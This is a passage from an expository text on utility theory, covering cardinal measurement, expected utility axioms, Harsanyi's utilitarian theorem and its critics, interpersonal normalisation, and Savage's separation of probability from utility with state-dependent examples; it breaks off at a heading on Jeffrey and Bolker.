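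Which rescalings of a utility function are permitted depends on what information its numbers are meant to carry. If they only rank sure options, nonnegative utilities can be squared, because squaring preserves their order. It is a separate question whether a statement whose truth changes under a permitted rescaling could still describe something real in the person's mind.

### Additive scales

A critic may reply that some of the permitted functions are more natural than others. Among those for the wine and bread preferences, log x + log y stands out because it is *additive*, meaning that it is the sum of a number for the wine and a number for the bread.

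Requiring additivity nearly fixes the scale. Suppose f(log x + log y) is also additive. Then raising wine from one given quantity to another must add the same amount to its value, however much bread there is. But the quantity of bread determines where on the scale of log x + log y that step begins, so f must turn equal steps into equal steps everywhere, and its graph must be a straight line. Additive functions for the same preferences therefore differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

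The extra information comes from trade-offs between the goods. This person is indifferent between one litre of wine with two loaves of bread and two litres with one loaf. On an additive scale, the second litre therefore adds as much utility as the second loaf. The person is also indifferent between two litres with two loaves and four litres with one, so the third and fourth litres together add the same amount. Wine therefore has diminishing marginal utility on this scale, because two more litres add only as much as the second litre did.

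Not all preferences allow such measurement. Someone who wants only complete pairs of shoes, and owns one pair, gains nothing from an extra left shoe alone or an extra right shoe alone, but does gain from both. On an additive scale each extra shoe would add 0, so both together would add 0 as well. The condition that this person violates is called *double cancellation*:

if (a, x) ≽ (b, y) and (b, z) ≽ (c, x), then (a, z) ≽ (c, y).

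Every additive function satisfies double cancellation, which one can check by adding the two inequalities and cancelling. Conversely, given continuity and some further background conditions, double cancellation is enough for an additive function of two goods to exist. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, treated goods that contribute independently as one of three situations that yield cardinal utility.

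Even when the condition holds, the preferences do not have to be represented by a sum. The function xy combines a number for the wine with a number for the bread by multiplying them. On that scale, the second loaf measures out equal *ratios* of utility instead of equal differences. Adding the second loaf doubles utility, and so does going from one litre of wine to two or from two to four. The sum and the product imply the same trade-offs, so writing the preferences as a sum is the economist's choice.

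### Least concave scales

The other main proposal is to choose a scale by its curvature. A concave utility function is *least concave* if every other concave function for the same preferences is a concave transformation of it. Debreu writes in *Least concave utility functions* (1976) that concave functions are of interest partly because they simplify proofs about exchange economies. He traces the question of when convex preferences can be represented by a concave function to Bruno de Finetti in 1949.

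Rockafellar gives a short proof that least concave functions also differ only in their zero and unit. Given two such functions, each is an increasing concave transformation of the other. The inverse of an increasing concave transformation is convex, so each transformation is both concave and convex, and its graph is therefore a straight line.

For the wine and bread preferences, the least concave function is √(xy). These preferences are *homothetic*, meaning that multiplying two bundles by the same positive number never changes which is better (lecture notes *Homotheticity and Separability*, 2023). In *An existence result and a characterization of the least concave utility*, Hosoya (2011) shows that if a utility function represents homothetic preferences and assigns 0 to the empty bundle, it is least concave exactly when multiplying a bundle by any positive number multiplies its utility by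 the same number. The function √(xy) meets this condition, since it doubles when both goods double, whereas xy quadruples.

So the two "natural" scales give different utility steps between the same bundles. On the least concave scale, the bundles (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have utilities 1, 2 and 3, so the two steps are equal. On the additive scale, the second step is smaller than the first. We can't use choices between bundles of wine and bread to decide between the two scales.

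A least concave scale requires preferences that favour mixtures, and it depends on how closely the indifference curves are spaced along straight lines through the set of bundles. Rockafellar proves that such a scale exists on any closed and bounded set of bundles with positive amounts of every good, if the indifference curves are smooth enough and have no flat stretches. He concludes that an agent can then essentially rely on cardinal utility.

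That conclusion depends too heavily on how people happen to measure quantities. Suppose money is the only good and the agent prefers more of it. Every concave utility function is then a concave transformation of the amount of money, so the least concave one is the amount itself. The rule would imply that everyone, rich or poor, has a constant marginal utility of money because we count money in pounds.

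The method also depends on a continuum of options. Kannai (2005), in *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets*, constructs concave utility functions for convex preferences over finitely many options, but finds the idea of a least concave one problematic there.

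## What expected utility fixes and what it leaves open

An ordering of sure outcomes does not determine how large the steps between their utilities are, which is why squaring the utilities reversed the ranking of Elster's two gambles. An agent's ranking of lotteries supplies the missing information. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that, if preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They took the probabilities as given, but Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to derive probabilities from preferences too.

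### The axioms

Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may themselves be lotteries. The axioms, in a common form, are:

- *Completeness* and *transitivity*: the agent has a preference ordering over all lotteries.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B for some p below 1, and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some q above 0. No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it spoils a lottery, and none is so good that even the smallest chance of it redeems one.
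- *Independence*: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- *Reduction*: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that yield the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, even if one of them has several stages.

The usual case for independence is that C cannot matter to the choice between A and B. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B before a coin toss. She gets what she chose if the coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. Her choice makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, so she can choose as if it will.

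The French economist Maurice Allais rejected this reasoning in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Replacing an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options turns the first choice into the second, so by independence the preference should not change. People with these preferences may still have a utility function on lotteries, but it cannot be an expected utility.

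### Building the function

Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Let G(p) be the gamble that yields coffee with probability p and water otherwise.

1. A higher chance of coffee is better. By independence, G(p) ≻ water whenever p is above 0. If p is greater than q, then G(q) amounts to a lottery that yields G(p) with probability q/p and water otherwise. Replacing that water with G(p) improves the lottery and turns it into G(p), so G(p) ≻ G(q).
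2. At exactly one probability, the agent is indifferent between tea and the gamble. As p rises from 0 to 1, G(p) changes at some cut-off from being worse than tea to being better. If the gamble at the cut-off were better than tea, then by continuity it would still be better with a slightly lower chance of coffee, so the cut-off would have to be lower. If it were worse, the cut-off would have to be higher. So the agent is indifferent there.
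3. Let the utility of tea be this probability, say 0.7. Coffee has utility 1 and water 0. Any other drink gets its utility in the same way.
4. Take any lottery and replace each drink with the gamble that is exactly as good. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. By reduction, the result is a single gamble on coffee and water, and its chance of coffee is the expected utility of the original lottery. By step 1, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

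For example, suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure tea and a 70% chance of coffee, with water otherwise. Then a lottery with a 30% chance of coffee, a 50% chance of tea and a 20% chance of water is exactly as good as a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% chance of coffee, with water otherwise. The agent therefore prefers a sure tea to the lottery.

The method does not need a best or a worst outcome. The textbook chapter *Preference* explains that any two outcomes of different value can be given the utilities 0 and 1. If a third outcome is better than both, we find the gamble between it and the outcome at 0 that the agent considers exactly as good as the outcome at 1. If that gamble offers a one-half chance of the third outcome, the third outcome has utility 2.

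The construction seems to assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which the ordinalists denied. *Preference* compares this to measuring other quantities that nobody can observe directly, which also requires assumptions about how those quantities affect what we can observe. The assumption can fail. If an agent has Allais's preferences, the construction will assign inconsistent utilities, and if an agent prefers tea to every gamble on coffee and water, however high the chance of coffee, it will assign no utility to tea.

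### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Suppose v is another function whose expectation ranks all lotteries as the agent does. Since tea is exactly as good as a 70% chance of coffee, v(tea) must equal 0.7 × v(coffee) + 0.3 × v(water). In general, for any outcome C with u(C) = p,

v(C) = p × v(coffee) + (1 − p) × v(water) = a × u(C) + b,

where a = v(coffee) − v(water), which is positive, and b = v(water). So v is a *positive affine transformation* of u. Conversely, every such transformation works. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expectation of au + b is a times the expectation of u, plus b, and this leaves the ranking unchanged.

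| | u | 100u + 50 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 150 | 1 |
| Tea | 0.7 | 120 | 0.49 |
| Water | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Step from water to tea, divided by step from tea to coffee | 7/3 | 7/3 | 49/51 |
| Expectation for an even chance of coffee or water | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |

The first two columns give water different numbers, and coffee is 1.43 times tea in one and 1.25 times tea in the other. These differences come from the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The steps from water to tea and from tea to coffee have the same ratio in both columns. That ratio is 0.7 to 0.3, which gives the odds of getting coffee rather than water at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and tea. The squares also rank the three drinks correctly, but they put the even gamble above tea, and this agent prefers tea to that gamble.

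### Other functions that rank lotteries identically

The function u is unique up to positive affine transformations only among functions whose *expectation* represents the agent's preferences over lotteries. Textbooks often omit this restriction and say that "expected utility is unique up to positive affine transformations". But the agent's preferences over lotteries are still just an ordering, so any strictly increasing transformation of expected utility represents them equally well. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, give the exponential as an example.

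Let W = exp(expected utility). Then W is 2.72 for coffee, 2.01 for tea, 1.65 for an even chance of coffee or water, and 1 for water. W ranks these and all other lotteries in the same order as expected utility. But the gap between water and tea is 1.44 times the gap between tea and coffee under W, and 2.33 times under expected utility.

The score of a lottery under W is the weighted geometric mean of its outcomes' scores, found by raising each outcome's score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The even gamble therefore scores √(2.72 × 1) = 1.65, whereas the average of its outcomes' scores is 1.86. One economist could describe the agent as maximising an average of u, and another as maximising a weighted product of exp(u). No choice between lotteries could favour one description over the other, just as no choice between bundles of wine and bread could decide between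 adding and multiplying.

Baccelli and Mongin call a function *absolutely cardinal* if the preferences alone determine everything about it except its zero and unit, and *relatively cardinal* if they do so only for a given form of representation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern function is relatively cardinal. It is still much more restricted than an ordinal utility function, because an economist who represents the preferences as an expectation can choose only the zero and unit.

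### What the numbers measure

Expected utility is older than the axioms, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer considered a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins 1 écu if that takes one toss, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Cramer suggested that the value of money to a person might grow only as its square root, which would make the game worth about 2.9 écus.

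Cramer used the satisfaction that money gives to explain gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked in the opposite direction, deriving utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose a woman is indifferent between £25 for sure and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, then u(£25) = ½, which fits Cramer's square-root function. Her utility function is the same whether she chooses this way because £25 gives her half the satisfaction of £100, or because her satisfaction is proportional to the money and she dislikes risk.

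In 1954 the economist Daniel Ellsberg drew this distinction between the index that Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used for riskless choices and the new index for risky ones. William Baumol went further in 1958 and set out to show that in the neoclassical sense the new index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure" (quoted by Econlib). Others thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had brought back the old cardinal utility. According to Baccelli and Mongin, those who welcomed its return ignored the fact that the new utility came from a theorem about representing preferences, and some of those who thought it a new cardinal utility wrongly took it to be absolutely cardinal. They also find that those who called u ordinal missed the extra restriction on it.

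The best argument that u measures more than an order uses even gambles. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), so u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The algebra alone does not show that this person prefers w to x *more* than y to z, though many participants in the debate drew that conclusion. That conclusion also requires the premise that people's choices between even gambles depend only on such differences in preference, and not on how they feel about risk.

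An independent measure of preference differences would provide a check. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested two methods in 1955. Someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer could choose between exchanging the toaster for a waffle iron and exchanging the waxer for a blender. Her choice would show which improvement she values more, without using a lottery. Another method is to ask how much she would pay for each exchange, but this assumes that her ranking of amounts of money does not depend on which appliances she has. Ten years later, Suppes and Duncan Luce knew of no experiment that had tried either method. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend the idea that choices can reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. According to Moscati, economists still disagree about whether u expresses how intensely people desire things.

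### Harsanyi's theorem

The dispute matters most in ethics. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Suppose that each member of society has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms, and so does an observer who ranks lotteries for society as a whole. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Then the observer's utility function must be

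a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b,

a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. If the observer also prefers a lottery whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, positive weights will do.

Two lotteries that give every individual the same expected utility must have the same value for the observer, so that value depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each individual's expected utility, and the observer's, in proportion to the chance of each lottery. The observer's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities plus a constant, because only such functions preserve these averages.

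Harsanyi took the individual utilities as measures of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the result is "primarily a representation theorem" about expressing preferences in numbers, because nothing in it connects the numbers that predict choices under risk with how well people's lives go.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility √w, where w is their own welfare level. One policy gives both of them welfare 4, and another gives Ann 9 and Ben 0. Harsanyi's observer, who adds their utilities, gets 2 + 2 = 4 for the first policy and 3 + 0 = 3 for the second, and so prefers the first. But total welfare is 8 under the first policy and 9 under the second, so a utilitarian in Bentham's sense prefers the second. The observer would be a utilitarian in that sense only if √w, rather than w, measured welfare.

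John Weymark added that the sum depends on how one represents the individuals' preferences. If we replace each person's expected utility by its exponential, the observer who weights everyone equally maximises the *product* of the new numbers rather than their sum, although no one's preferences have changed. Harsanyi was not persuaded, and called it a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" to rank policies by adding up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare.

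### Two defences of Harsanyi

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare and use it to defend Harsanyi. They assume that a classical utilitarian, who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, can also rank lotteries in a way that satisfies the axioms and respects unanimous indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities also represents the utilitarian's ranking of sure outcomes. If people's welfare levels can vary independently enough, two sums that represent the same ordering can differ only in zero and unit, so each person's welfare must be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

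The example of Ann and Ben shows what happens otherwise. The classical utilitarian is indifferent between welfare levels (9, 0) and (0, 9), so a weighted sum of √w must give the two people equal weights to match. That sum ranks (4, 4) above (9, 0), while the utilitarian ranks them the other way. To keep summing w, the utilitarian has to break one of the conditions. Suppose the utilitarian ranks lotteries by expected total welfare and must choose between a sure (4, 4) and a coin toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9). The utilitarian chooses the coin toss, because its expected total is 9 and the sure total is 8. But Ann and Ben each get an expected utility of 1.5 from the coin toss and 2 from the sure (4, 4), so they both prefer the sure (4, 4).

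This makes an independent measure of welfare harder for a utilitarian to defend, but not incoherent. One can also reject the conditions. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair planner with one indivisible good may be indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, yet prefer to toss a coin, which violates independence. Fleurbaey has himself questioned whether society should respect unanimous preferences between risky options. The argument also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, so it supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

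In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves denies that Sen's demand has enough content to need an answer. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not what counts as twice as big. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. People agreed roughly on which lives were better, but their usage did not fix one scale for how much better. Harsanyi could therefore make the word precise by adopting the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and still be talking about well-being.

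Greaves's case depends on there being no better scale already in use, and she considers three candidates. If well-being is happiness, one could count the steps between distinguishable levels of happiness, assuming there are finitely many between any two. Happiness might also turn out to be something physical with its own scale, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Or a life's value might be a sum of separate contributions from health, education, housing and so on, in which case additivity would fix the scale. Greaves doubts that the contributions are separate. She also sees no reason why a step in brain states would match what people regard as an important improvement, whereas a scale based on rankings of lotteries at least reflects how much each change matters. She presents her conclusion about past usage as tentative.

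If Greaves is right, the choice between (4, 4) and (9, 0) is still real, and Harsanyi's axioms still favour the first when the weights are equal. We could describe that preference either as maximising total welfare or as giving extra weight to the badly off, and the difference would be only verbal. Sen's objection still applies for anyone who thinks people can judge the size of a gain in welfare without thinking about gambles.

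Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and Mathias Risse have identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it justifies Harsanyi's interpretation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for the summing part of utilitarianism.

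### Adding one person's utility to another's

Even if u measures welfare, each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so adding utilities across people isn't meaningful. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility by 1 and lowers Ben's by 2, so the total falls by 1. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 3 represents her preferences equally well, but then the total rises by 1.

The free unit causes this reversal. If the same people exist under every option, changing Ann's zero adds the same number to every option's total, so it cannot change which total is higher. Changing her zero does affect who counts as worse off, and it can affect comparisons between populations of different sizes.

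Harsanyi's weights do not solve the problem. A weight of 3 on Ann's utility has the same effect as a weight of 1 on utilities three times as large, so "give everyone equal weight" means nothing until someone fixes the units. Greaves accepts this criticism and leaves it out of her defence. Fleurbaey and Mongin cite work by Edi Karni, by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, and by Uzi Segal in which a normalisation fixes the weights.

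The simplest normalisation gives each person's best option utility 1 and worst option utility 0. Another gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's mean utility. The two rules can disagree. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must choose one of 26 restaurants, A to Z. Ann loves A and is indifferent among the other 25. Ben and Cal both like 13 restaurants equally, including B, and dislike the other 13 equally, including A.

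Under the 0-to-1 rule, A scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and B scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so they go to B.

To equalise the variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation. On the 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation is 5/26 for Ann, because 25 of her 26 utilities are the same, and 1/2 for Ben and Cal. Ann's gain from A instead of B is therefore 26/5 = 5.2, while Ben and Cal lose 2 each. A now wins by 1.2.

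Neither rule gives a stable answer. If 16 restaurants close, leaving A, B and eight others, and Ben and Cal still like exactly half of those left, Ann's gain under equal variance falls to 3.33. Ben and Cal's combined loss is still 4, so the rule now picks B. Yet nobody has changed their preference between A and B, or how they would gamble on the two.

Under the 0-to-1 rule, those closures don't change the group's choice, but a new opening can. Suppose a restaurant opens that would make Ben and Cal ill, so that each finds A exactly as good as an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of the new place. Ann finds it no worse than B and no better than A, so for her A has utility 1 and B has 0. For Ben and Cal, the new restaurant has utility 0, A has 0.8 and B has 1. A scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and B scores 2, so the group switches to A because of a restaurant that none of them would choose.

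Fixing the list permanently, for example by including every life a person might lead, would stop the reversals. But it would not show that everyone's best and worst possible lives are equally far apart, or that everyone's utilities vary equally.

### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi also proposed comparing people through *extended* preferences, which rank combinations of living conditions and personal characteristics. For example, someone might prefer having Ann's circumstances and character to having Ben's. His second theorem concerns an impartial observer with such preferences, who has an equal chance of being anyone.

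Extended preferences can settle whether Ann is better off than Ben only if different people's extended preferences agree. Harsanyi and Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that they must agree. They reasoned that any difference between two people's preferences has a cause, such as upbringing. If that cause is included among the things they have preferences about, the difference disappears.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a man's preferences about comfort c and excitement e depend on his age t:

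U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If c = 100 and e = 10, then, with logarithms to base 10, U is 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50. This increase doesn't mean that he likes getting older, because multiplying U by 100/t gives another function that represents exactly the same preferences at every age, with values of 6 at age 20 and 3 at age 50. The function contains a separate ordering of comfort and excitement for each age, and each ordering has its own free scale. Similarly, a function that lists every cause of everyone's preferences describes many people's orderings in one formula without putting them on a common scale.

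Broome gives himself as a counterexample. He prefers an academic's life and character to a financial adviser's life and character, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows that he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser, but his current values still influence him when he thinks about that life.

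A second argument for agreement is that if Broome took on *all* of the adviser's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would remain. That life would therefore be as good for him as it is for the adviser, and as it would be for anyone else who imagined living it. Broome accepts this, but it shows that everyone has the same extended preferences only if people prefer whatever would be better for them. Preferring a life does not make it better, since the adviser is not better off than someone else merely because Broome prefers the adviser's life. Rational and well-informed people might still prefer the better life because they recognise that it is better. Broome doubts this too, since he and the adviser may disagree only in what they value. He is sure that we can compare people's well-being, but concludes that the comparison must rest on something other than preferences.

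### Payoffs in games

Much of game theory does not require such comparisons. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose separately between restaurants A and B. Both want to eat together, but Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B. The table gives Ann's utility first and Ben's second.

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Both going to A is an equilibrium, and so is both going to B. In a third, each chooses at random. If Ben goes to A with probability q, Ann expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, so she is indifferent when q = 1/3. Similarly, Ben is indifferent when Ann goes to A with probability 2/3.

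If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10 and add 3, she expects 20q + 3 from A and 13 − 10q from B, so she is still indifferent when q = 1/3. In general, replacing a player's utility u by au + b, with a > 0, changes the expected payoff of each of that player's strategies from E to aE + b, whatever the other players do, so the same strategies have the highest expected payoff. The other players' payoffs have not changed, so their best strategies are also the same, and every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. No new equilibria appear, because the same argument applies when we reverse the rescaling.

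Squaring Ann's utilities would preserve the two equilibria in which nobody randomises, since those depend only on how she ranks sure outcomes. But the third would change, because she would then be indifferent when 4q = 1 − q, or q = 1/5.

Rescaling utilities can change how the total payoffs at two equilibria compare. In the original table, Ann and Ben's utilities add up to 3 whether both go to A or both go to B. After the rescaling, they add up to 24 at A and 15 at B, although both players would behave exactly as before.

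## Separating probability from utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given, but most risks come without stated probabilities. Someone who takes an umbrella acts on their own estimate of the chance of rain. Their choice depends both on how likely they think each possibility is and on how much they value each outcome, so an observer has to work out the two together.

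### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a method for separating probability from utility in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished *states* of the world, exactly one of which is true, from *consequences*, which are what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. For example, a £10 bet on rain pays £10 in every state where it rains and nothing in the others.

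The agent has a preference ordering over all acts. Savage's other postulates include the following:

- *Sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, those states do not affect which act the agent prefers.
- *Same tastes in every event*: an agent who prefers x to y for certain also prefers getting x to getting y if a particular event occurs, unless she does not care what she gets in that event.
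- *Same bets for every prize*: an agent who would rather bet on one event than on another would do so whatever the prize.

We get an agent's probabilities from the bets she prefers. If she would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. To get numbers, Savage assumed that there are infinitely many states and that we can divide them as finely as we like. Suppose we divide them into 1,000 events, and the agent is equally happy to bet on any of them. If a bet on rain is as good to her as a bet on 300 of these events, her probability of rain is 0.3. Acts then amount to lotteries with known probabilities, and utilities follow as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

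By Savage's theorem, an agent who satisfies all the postulates always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The agent's preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and the utility function up to positive affine transformations.

### Different beliefs behind the same bets

If an agent would rather win £10 when it rains than when it stays dry, we can infer that she thinks rain more likely, but only if £10 is worth the same to her in both cases. The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only under the same assumption, which he made by giving each consequence the same utility in every state.

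Consider two states and bets that pay m₁ pounds in the first and m₂ in the second. (Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many states, but close variants cover finite cases.) One agent thinks the states equally likely, and her utility is the amount of money. Another gives the states probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and m pounds have utility 2m for him in the first state and 2m/3 in the second. Their expected utilities are

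first agent: 1/2 × m₁ + 1/2 × m₂

second agent: 1/4 × 2m₁ + 3/4 × 2m₂/3 = 1/2 × m₁ + 1/2 × m₂.

The two agents give every bet the same value, so they always choose alike. The second agent thinks the second state is three times as likely as the first, but he values a pound only a third as much in that state.

We can construct such a redescription for any agent who satisfies Savage's postulates, because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. If p is the agent's probability function and q is any other that is positive wherever p is, replacing p with q and multiplying the utilities in each state by p/q leaves expected utilities unchanged. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that one could even attribute the same beliefs to all such agents and explain every difference in how they bet by differences in utility.

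We also cannot tell from an agent's preferences which states she gives probability 0. If she does not care what she gets in some state, she may think the state impossible, or she may think it likely but have no use for any prize there. We can conclude about her beliefs only that she gives positive probability to any state in which she does care what she gets.

The agent's bets determine more about her utility than about her probabilities. Baccelli notes that in each state with positive probability, the redescription changes only the zero and unit of utility. Her attitude to risk and the order of her utility differences therefore stay the same, as they do when 2m or 2m/3 replaces m. Her bets leave open only how a pound in one state compares in value with a pound in another.

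### The man whose wife is ill

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, which Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. He thinks she is as likely to survive as a fair coin is to land heads. But if he could choose between receiving $100 if she survives and $100 if the coin lands heads, he would choose the first, because money would mean little to him if she died. By Savage's method, this choice implies that he thinks survival is more likely than heads.

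Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to him after her death. A $100 bet on her survival then has an expected utility of 1/2 × 100 = 50, and a $100 bet on her death has an expected utility of 1/2 × 50 = 25. Savage's method attributes this difference entirely to probability, so it puts her chance of survival at 2/3 instead of 1/2. If money would be worth nothing to him after her death, the method puts her chance at 1. These figures would badly mislead someone who wanted the man's honest opinion of the operation, perhaps because he is a surgeon.

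Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, compares these cases with others in which the man's choices do violate Savage's postulates. Suppose that m dollars have utility m if she survives, but √m if she dies, because he would become more cautious. He still gives the operation an even chance of success, and a 1/10 chance of success within an hour. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on a success within an hour (1/10 × 100 = 10) than on her death (1/2 × 10 = 5). With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (1/2 × 3 = 1.5) than on the quick success (1/10 × 9 = 0.9). Because his preference between the bets changes with the prize, an observer can tell that they don't simply reflect his beliefs. If her death would instead halve the value of every dollar, an observer could not detect this from his choices.

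Savage replied later that month. He thought the difficulty serious, and suggested making the wife's fate part of the consequence, so that having $100 with her alive differs from having $100 with her dead. But his theory includes an act for every way of assigning consequences to states, so one act gives the man $100 and a living wife even in states where the operation kills her. Savage was willing to talk about such acts, and remarked that he would not mind being hanged if it did no harm to his health or reputation.

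Savage's construction relies on such acts because it uses *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, treat this as a problem in its own right and propose a solution. Burkhard Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

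### Dollars and yen

In a 1990 example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, an agent is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays $1 in a different one of three states. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must give each state a probability of 1/3.

But the states differ in the exchange rate. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. The agent is therefore also indifferent between bets that pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third. If a *yen* is worth the same in every state, then

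100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃,

so the probabilities are about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270.

An observer who offers only dollar bets and another who offers only yen bets would both find that the agent satisfies the postulates. Each would derive a unique set of probabilities, but the two sets would differ. If one observer offered both currencies, the agent would violate the postulate that tastes are the same in every event. She prefers 100 yen to 90 cents in the first state, where the yen are worth a dollar, but not in the third, where they are worth 67 cents. This shows that the two currencies can't both keep their value across the states, but it doesn't show which one does, if either.

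Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, describes the assumption that constant acts have constant utility as a convention that no choice could refute. Stricter postulates would not help, because the agent in the dollar bets already behaves exactly as Savage's postulates require.

### What further evidence would settle it

Drèze, a Belgian economist, began work on the problem in 1961. His approach relied on people's ability to influence which state occurs. The man might, for example, find his wife a better surgeon. Someone with such influence wants to know the stakes before deciding how hard to try. Drèze therefore needed evidence of whether people would rather learn which bet they hold before or after the outcome is settled.

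A simplified case, in which the observer can see what the agent does, shows why influence helps. Suppose that the agent in the two-state example can take some action that costs her nothing. After taking it, she values each pound in the first state twice as highly as before, and each pound in the second state two-thirds as highly. If the action changes only the probabilities, it must have multiplied them by 2 and 2/3. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so if p was the original probability of the first state,

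2p + 2/3 × (1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 1/4.

An original probability of 1/2 is impossible, because the new probabilities would then add up to 4/3.

This method cannot separate beliefs from utilities for events the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. It also assumes that the act does not affect utilities. Baccelli shows that if both probabilities and utilities may depend on the act, the changes can cancel out, and choices again fail to determine beliefs. This is a realistic worry, since effort is usually unpleasant.

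Karni and David Schmeidler used hypothetical preferences instead. They asked the agent to rank lotteries with stated probabilities, where each outcome is a state paired with a prize. In the two-state example, suppose the agent says she would give up £1 in the first state for £3 in the second if the states were equally likely. A pound in the first state is then worth three times as much to her as a pound in the second. In real bets, though, she exchanges £1 in the first state for £1 in the second, so she must think the second state is three times as likely.

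The extra evidence is what a person thinks about choices that nobody can offer. No experimenter can give the man a lottery that determines whether his wife lives, and he may not know what he would prefer. Baccelli argues that relying on such evidence is unavoidable, because any complete solution has to count some attitudes that go beyond choices as preferences. Accepting this is a large concession for economists who define preference as choice.

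*Subjective expected utility theory with state-dependent preferences* (Karni, 1993) instead uses a separate mapping for each state to show how the value of consequences changes. For the yen bets, the mapping might match 100 yen in the first state with 125 in the second and 150 in the third. The observer can then apply Savage's method to the matched prizes instead of equal ones. But choosing the mapping raises the old problem, since the observer cannot tell from the agent's bets whether matched prizes have equal utility.

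### Jeffrey and Bolker

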